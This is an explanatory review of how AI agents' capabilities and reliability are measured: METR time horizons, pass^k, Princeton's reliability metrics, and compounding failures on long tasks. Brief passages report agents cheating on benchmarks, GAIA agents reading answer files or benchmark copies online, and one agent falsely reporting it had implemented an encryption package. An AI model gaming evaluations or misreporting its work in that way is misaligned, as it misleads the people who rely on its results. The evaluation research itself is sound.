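METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for assessing the model's risks, but it means this conclusion is not independent evidence for the trend. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, but it reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

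Cheating is a particular problem for estimates of growth. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the rule for scoring cheating mostly affects the latest points on the chart, which changes the slope of the trend line.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

Exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in minutes, does not necessarily mean exponential growth in ability. To say how much better one model is than another, researchers would need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property.

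Nguyen and Fithian looked for one such failure in METR's data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures across all the systems. They then modeled how difficulty changes with human time using a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can vary.

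Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do the easier tasks in this range can probably do many of the harder ones too. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

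To check that the spline was not just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups by family. They fitted their models to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The average predictions were better on all 12 of their measures than those of a version of METR's method that gives every agent's curve the same steepness. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

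In the same study, repeated runs of a task tended to have the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an agent eight times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it on eight unrelated tasks, which is another reason why adding runs cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks.

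Models could have crossed the flat stretch quickly without improving much, so it may well have exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. All of that growth took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their models also give each system an ability score without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's plotted horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on the suite well, even where its values are poor estimates of time. This may not hold for longer tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty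 will keep rising at the same rate beyond the current range. The tasks that METR added in November need the same check.

### Errors that cancel out

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Suppose four successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, but the people METR timed were all unusually slow, so each true horizon is half as long. The corrected horizons are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours, which still double from each model to the next.

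ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 confirms this on METR's data. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, while the reanalysis carried the uncertainty about those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might be a little over four hours, or 23 hours. At recent rates, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in four or five months.

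Errors could change the doubling time only if they affect short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the people who attempted the easy ones would have. The public data cannot settle whether this happened. If it did, the recorded times for the hardest tasks are too short, the latest models' horizons are underestimated, and the true growth is faster than it looks. The random errors in human times make growth look faster than it is, because they inflate only the latest models' horizons.

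Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to 12 in just under a year, or roughly a doubling every three months. METR's adjustment for errors in human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours but makes little difference to models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the doubling time becomes about four months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, at 5.3 hours, the doubling time would still be a little under five months.

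The doubling time returns to seven months only if Opus 4.6's time horizon is at the bottom of its interval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is at the top of its own. That is unlikely, because METR ran both models on largely the same tasks. An unusually easy set would have raised both estimates, and most of the error would have cancelled out when comparing them.

### Direction, rate and level

Time horizons have clearly grown. The lowest plausible horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 46 times the highest plausible one for the first version of GPT-4, and none of the adjustments above is nearly large enough to close that gap.

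The growth rate is less certain, but for METR's kind of software task, a doubling time of three to five months since early 2025 fits the evidence better than the original estimate of seven. The difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months is too small to be meaningful, given how much the result depends on the tasks and the starting year.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also considers a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would lead to very different predictions of where it levels off. That is a good reason not to publish a predicted ceiling, but it also means that the data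 so far cannot rule one out.

The absolute length of the time horizon is the least reliable part of the record. Depending on the analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon was from about 5 to 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was from 11 to more than 270 hours. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it applies only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter horizons in real research work.

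The level also matters most for the chart's boldest interpretation, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest this, but METR itself rejects the inference from its chart to whole jobs. The doubling time shows how quickly agents are improving at METR's tasks. Forecasting the effect on jobs also requires knowing how long a task agents can complete in ordinary work, which the chart does not measure.

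## Does an agent that can do a task do it every time?

METR's 50% time horizon averages over many tasks and runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has completed a task once will complete it again. Researchers measure that by running the agent on the same task several times.

### Counting repeated runs

Researchers commonly use three measures. They calculate each one for a single task from the number of runs, n, and the number of successes, c, then average over all the tasks to get the benchmark's score.

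| Measure | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single run succeeds | c / n |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k runs that can be picked from n. The last two formulas estimate pass^k as the share of these sets in which every run succeeded, and pass@k as the share with at least one success.

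The most useful measure depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 fairly describes what the agent offers. An airline using an agent to issue refunds can't discard the failed attempts, so it needs to know pass^k.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 runs and k is 8. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of raising the success rate, 0.8, to the eighth power gives a much higher figure, 17%.

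The shortcut would be correct if the agent's true success rate were known to be 80% and its runs were independent, but the 80% is an estimate from ten runs. Raising that estimate to the eighth power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. Nine successes would give 43%, and seven would give 6%. For an agent whose true rate is 80%, the shortcut gives a pass^8 of 29% on average across all possible results of ten runs. The formula that counts sets is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value, 17%.

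An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single task. With ten runs and k of 8, the formula can produce only four values: 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for anything less. The agent with a true rate of 80% would get zero about a third of the time and 100% about one time in nine. Estimates are this noisy whenever k is close to n, because there are few possible sets of k runs and they overlap heavily. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of the noise, but a benchmark with a few dozen tasks needs many more runs per task than k.

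### Where real agents fall

The two imaginary agents from earlier both average 50%. Agent A always passes the same half of its tasks, while agent B passes each task on half of its attempts.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Nobody can work out pass^k from a published average, since the same 50% is compatible with anything from 0.4% to 50%.

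METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rates on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, its pass^8 on the whole group would be about 37% and its pass@8 about 63%. These figures are much closer to agent A's than to agent B's, and they fit Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way. The true pass^8 is probably somewhat lower, though. METR now makes six runs per task, and an agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all six more than half the time, so GPT-5 would sometimes fail some of the tasks it passed in every run.

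The measure pass^k came into use in 2024 with tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The tau-bench paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 below 25% on the shop tasks.

A more recent benchmark reports all three measures side by side. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, tested agents on 75 tasks from the administration of American healthcare, using simulated versions of 20 healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Once an agent submits a step, it can't take the step back, so a success on the second try is worth little. The best of 30 combinations of model and harness was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with these results over three runs per task:

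| Type of work | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an insurer to approve treatment | 18.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewing such requests for the insurer | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Planning a patient's care | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| All tasks | 28.0% | 38.7% | 18.7% |

The same agent resembles A in one kind of work and B in another. It completed 11 of the 25 insurer reviews at least once in three attempts, and 10 of those all three times. It completed 12 of the 25 care plans at least once, but only one of them all three times. Part of the difference could be because care planning includes a conversation with a simulated patient, which may go differently on each run. The numbers are rough because there are so few tasks. Chen and colleagues put the 95% interval for the overall pass^3 at about 11% to 28%.

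Differences among the people an agent deals with could plausibly cause it to fail. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities and found pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task. They had only 19 conversations across five tasks and four kinds of customer, so the result is little more than a reason to run a larger test.

### Twelve measures of reliability

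An agent might pass a task eight times in a row and still fail when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore treat success on repeated runs as one part of reliability. They found four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making certify equipment: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether it can predict its own failures (predictability), and how much damage those failures do (safety). They then defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

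| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
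| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated technical faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with data formats and tool interfaces changed |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with instructions reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, with runs grouped by confidence |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
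| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

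Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. By design, the score doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds or fails, only on how often the runs agree, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

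The formula changed between the preprint and the final paper. The Princeton group publishes its results on the website of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula contained a statistical error that gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The old scores were therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. They are easy to interpret but not comparable with the new ones.

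### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 public validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. They used one harness for each benchmark, and each agent attempted every task five times.

They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Runs can still differ at that setting because servers round numbers slightly differently as their load changes. This can change a token early in a run, which can lead to a different series of actions.

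To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitate hurried typing. A question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and introduced faults such as timeouts or server errors into a fifth of tool calls. To test predictability, they asked each agent after each task to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund amount or a skipped identity check.

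### What the agents did

Outcome consistency was modest for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and their use of time and tokens varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. They were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order.

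The published tau-bench figures also allow an estimate of pass^3 for individual models. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs could have given 79.2% or 80.0% but nothing in between, so these figures appear to rest on fewer runs than the paper describes. With three runs, an outcome consistency of 0.829 means that all runs agreed on 21 tasks. Given 62 successes in total, the agent must have passed 18 or 19 tasks every time. The same calculation works for Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

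| Model | Released | pass@1 | Outcome consistency | Tasks on which all runs agreed | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 19 of 26 | 4–12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 20 of 26 | 46–50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 21 of 26 | 69–73% |

If GPT-5.5 had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be 50%. It is closer to the steady agent A than to the erratic B. Accuracy on these tasks hardly rises above GPT-5.5's level. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.1%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, an unattributed *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* has Claude Fable 5 first at 79.9%, with five other models within 1.2 points. One of those five costs about a thirtieth as much per task. Scores this close suggest that the benchmark no longer separates strong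 models, and averages alone can't show which models repeat their successes.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more. Another reason is probably that an agent counts as consistent if it fails a task every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, ties with three agents that score above 68% for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84.

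Most agents scored close to 1 when tested with technical faults and changed data formats, but their scores differed a lot when tasks were reworded. On GAIA, rewording left one agent's accuracy unchanged and cut another's by a third. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real breakdowns better than rewording. But the fault test was mild. In the published code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so an agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its tool calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents handle serious outages well.

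Rewording the task hurt performance less on tau-bench than on GAIA. A customer-service agent on tau-bench has a limited set of actions, and a refund request leads to the same few tool calls however the customer words it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the task can start a different web search and make the whole run go wrong.

The agents' confidence became more realistic over time, mainly because newer models overestimate themselves less. Progress was uneven on discrimination, a separate measure of how well an agent can tell its good answers from its bad ones, where guessing would score 0.5. On tau-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, 79.2%, but a discrimination score of only 0.57. A user could learn from its confidence that it is usually right, but almost nothing about which answers to check.

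Newer models broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku committed a violation in 64% of its tau-bench runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model. When GPT-5.5 did break a rule, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-4o made all these judgements, and Rabanser and colleagues list its reliability among the study's limitations.

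### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, others required the agent to cancel flights that it could not cancel under the airline's policy, and some tasks required bookings on past dates.

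An earlier round of results shows how much faulty tasks affect a score. OpenAI's model, at its highest reasoning setting, completes 51.6% of all 50 tasks in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% of the 26 sound tasks in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If both results come from the same runs, the agent was marked as passing only about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks. Its calibration also rises from 0.68 to 0.81 when those tasks are removed, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task, says it is confident and is marked wrong.

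Removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency across agents. When an answer key is wrong, a correct agent fails every time, and those repeated failures raise its outcome consistency score. A fault in the harness can have the same effect. While preparing the final paper, the Princeton group discovered that missing software had made its GAIA agent fail every task that came with an Excel file.

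The same audit found errors that favoured the agents. The folder with each GAIA task held a file containing the answer, and in many runs the agent went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The group fixed both problems before producing the final results. Its older leaderboard had a similar problem, and Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page records the removal of one agent whose harness contained examples from the test.

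### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On both benchmarks combined, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

These ranges are hard to compare because few agents could ever get a reliability score near zero. An agent that succeeds at random on half its runs would average about 0.2 for outcome consistency with five runs, and one that always states a confidence of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.75. A fairer comparison is how far agents fall short of a perfect score, and by that measure reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, the shortfall in accuracy drops by about 70%, from 83 points to 25, and the shortfall in reliability drops by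 nearly 60%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

Reliability also follows accuracy closely in these data, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but that isn't quite true of the Brier score. An agent that always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, although its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures in either case. Predictability, which the Brier score measures, varies more between agents than consistency or robustness does, so much of the measured gain in reliability may just be a gain in accuracy.

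For someone who needs a task done every time, pass^k is also a better guide than outcome consistency. On these 26 tau-bench tasks, outcome consistency rose by just 0.03 in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while pass^3 rose by at least 19 percentage points, the same as accuracy.

The GAIA results support Rabanser and colleagues better. An agent's accuracy and outcome consistency together determine its pass^2, the probability that two runs of a task both succeed, to within a couple of points. GPT-5.5 averages 62.8% accuracy on GAIA, but its pass^2 is only about half. Another agent in the study averages 54.7% and has a pass^2 of 46–47%. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by eight points in accuracy but only about two or three in pass^2. The Princeton group also reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable overall on GAIA than its predecessor.

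It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, because two benchmarks are a narrow sample and their results differ. A different harness might also change the results, and Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex. None of the 15 models tested belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families.

The temperature setting could bias the study's results in two ways. Rabanser and colleagues note that a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents in normal use, where some randomness can improve accuracy. But models that reason at length before answering, including many of the newer ones, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings. If those defaults add randomness that the older models didn't have, the study understates how quickly consistency improved.

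### Would a good enough agent be reliable anyway?

Greater capability might eventually make separate tests of reliability pointless, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. Pass^k can be used to measure the gap. For any average success rate, pass^8 is lowest if the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and highest if it always passes some tasks and never passes the others.

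| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

An average success rate of 99% mostly tells us whether an agent will succeed eight times in a row, but we can infer very little about that from an average of 80%, roughly what the best agents score on the corrected tau-bench tasks. The objection is therefore right about easy benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered. But researchers keep replacing those with harder ones, on which scores start low again, and people keep giving agents harder work. Even perfect accuracy on a fixed set of instructions also doesn't show how an agent responds when the instructions are reworded.

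Two agents with the same accuracy may also need very different supervision. If an agent always fails on the same kind of request, its owner can send those requests to a person, but if different requests fail from run to run, someone has to check every result. When a person reviews each result anyway, as programmers usually do with a coding assistant, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can save a lot of work. Variation can even be helpful, for example in a tool that suggests ideas.

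An agent that works unsupervised has to meet a much higher standard, which depends on how often people use it. If it handles 100 requests a day and has a 99% chance of succeeding on each, it will get through only about 37% of days without a failure.

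## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the agent completes the task with probability q^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

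This calculation treats every error as fatal, but agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − r).

| Steps done correctly | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
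| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

In theory, an agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors is exactly as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. In practice, repairs take time and tokens, and an agent can't take back a message it has sent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs its mistakes has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

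### The half-life model

Few real tasks divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed using human time instead. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

**S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)**

Here t is the time a task takes a human, S(t) is the chance of success, and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which in this model is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord thought a good fit would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all necessary, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

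The constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes therefore implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The fit is worse for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 25. The constant-failure-rate model also gives GPT-5 a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while METR's logistic curve gives about 25%.

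METR read the 25 minutes off a fitted curve, before correcting the software error that made its curves too flat. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted a steeper curve to GPT-5's results on the same suite. It implies a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. On METR's newer suite, however, Zhao's estimates imply a ratio below 0.25 for 19 of 20 models. The half-life model therefore seems too optimistic about short tasks, though the GPT-5 figures probably overstate the size of the error.

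### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the people METR timed had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this decline is steeper for people.

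Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow, because the same curve can arise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

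Repeated runs can test whether the failure rate is constant during a task. If it is, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. Zhao found that pairs of runs by leading models usually did better than that. For the typical leading model, requiring two successes was like making the task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, not twice as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But when Zhao used only the tasks in METR's newer suite that people had completed and timed, the evidence was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

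Both readings also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96 than when it ended at step 48.

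Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens. The experiment used small models and no tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the experiment does show that a long task can be harder from the start. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded in the end, so this effect can't be detected from them. Zhao suggests that benchmarks also record whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

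### Following a plan over many steps

An agent can fail a long task because it makes a bad plan or because it carries out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan by telling models exactly what to do and giving them all the information they needed. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

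Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

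To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Smaller models showed such a drop, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate.

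Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, including for the largest of these models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model's own earlier errors make later errors more likely. A plausible reason is that models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another mistake.

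Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do at most six without it, while Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 with it and GPT-5 did 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in every 10,000 steps.

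Reasoning does not remove every effect of length, since length still affected both of Zhao's models, which also reasoned before answering. Much newer models still decline as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D worlds in which one event must cause the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as much as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex CLI, so the effect of length also depends on the harness.

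### Building on flawed work

A model that recalculates a sum can ignore its earlier answers, but a coding agent has to work with the code it has already changed. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested this with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of related bugs. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the bugs under three conditions:

| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed |
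|---|---|
| Code with all earlier bugs correctly repaired | 58.9% |
| Code as the agent left it, with a new conversation | 36.5% |
| Code as the agent left it, with the old conversation kept | 36.9% |

The first bug in each chain starts from the same code in every condition, so the drop on later bugs must be about 33 points, not 22. Keeping the conversation made almost no difference, so a lack of memory between bugs does not explain the drop. In some cases, the flaws in the code came from an agent changing files it should have left alone. In others, the agent had made only part of a repair, and a later fix failed its tests although it was correct.

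Agents also tend to accept flawed work that they inherit. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave agents projects that another agent had left unfinished, and looked at the tests that the inherited code failed. Agents passed 73–88% of these tests when they started from the original project, but only 14–48% when they continued the earlier work, even though every agent inspected the inherited changes. One agent reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package, although neither it nor its predecessor had changed the file that needed changing. When the same agent started from the original project, it changed that file.

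This resembles self-conditioning, but the cause may be different. An agent is often right to trust the existing code, and starting again has its own drawbacks, but it is hard to know when the earlier work is wrong.

### Success by length of task

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report the largest of these experiments to vary task length directly. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of human completion time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table gives the results for the simpler harness. The last three columns show average partial credit, from 0 to 1.

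| Human time | pass@1 | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The results support the claim that longer tasks are generally harder, although average success does not fall between the two longest groups. They also support the claim that the effect depends on the kind of work. Document tasks that take people 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length may need 15–25. That difference could explain why document scores barely fall as tasks get longer, and it fits the idea that the number of steps matters more than the time a person would take.

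Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than compounding predicts, but their data do not support this in general. They assume that tasks in the second group have twice as many steps as the shortest tasks, and those in the third group four times as many. On that assumption, Qwen3 30B, which passed 76% of the shortest tasks, should have passed 33% in the third group, but it passed only 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better in the third group than this calculation predicts. Tasks in that group take people 30–120 minutes, at least six times as long as the shortest tasks, which take up to five minutes. If the number of steps were instead assumed to grow in proportion to human time, compounding would predict even lower success.

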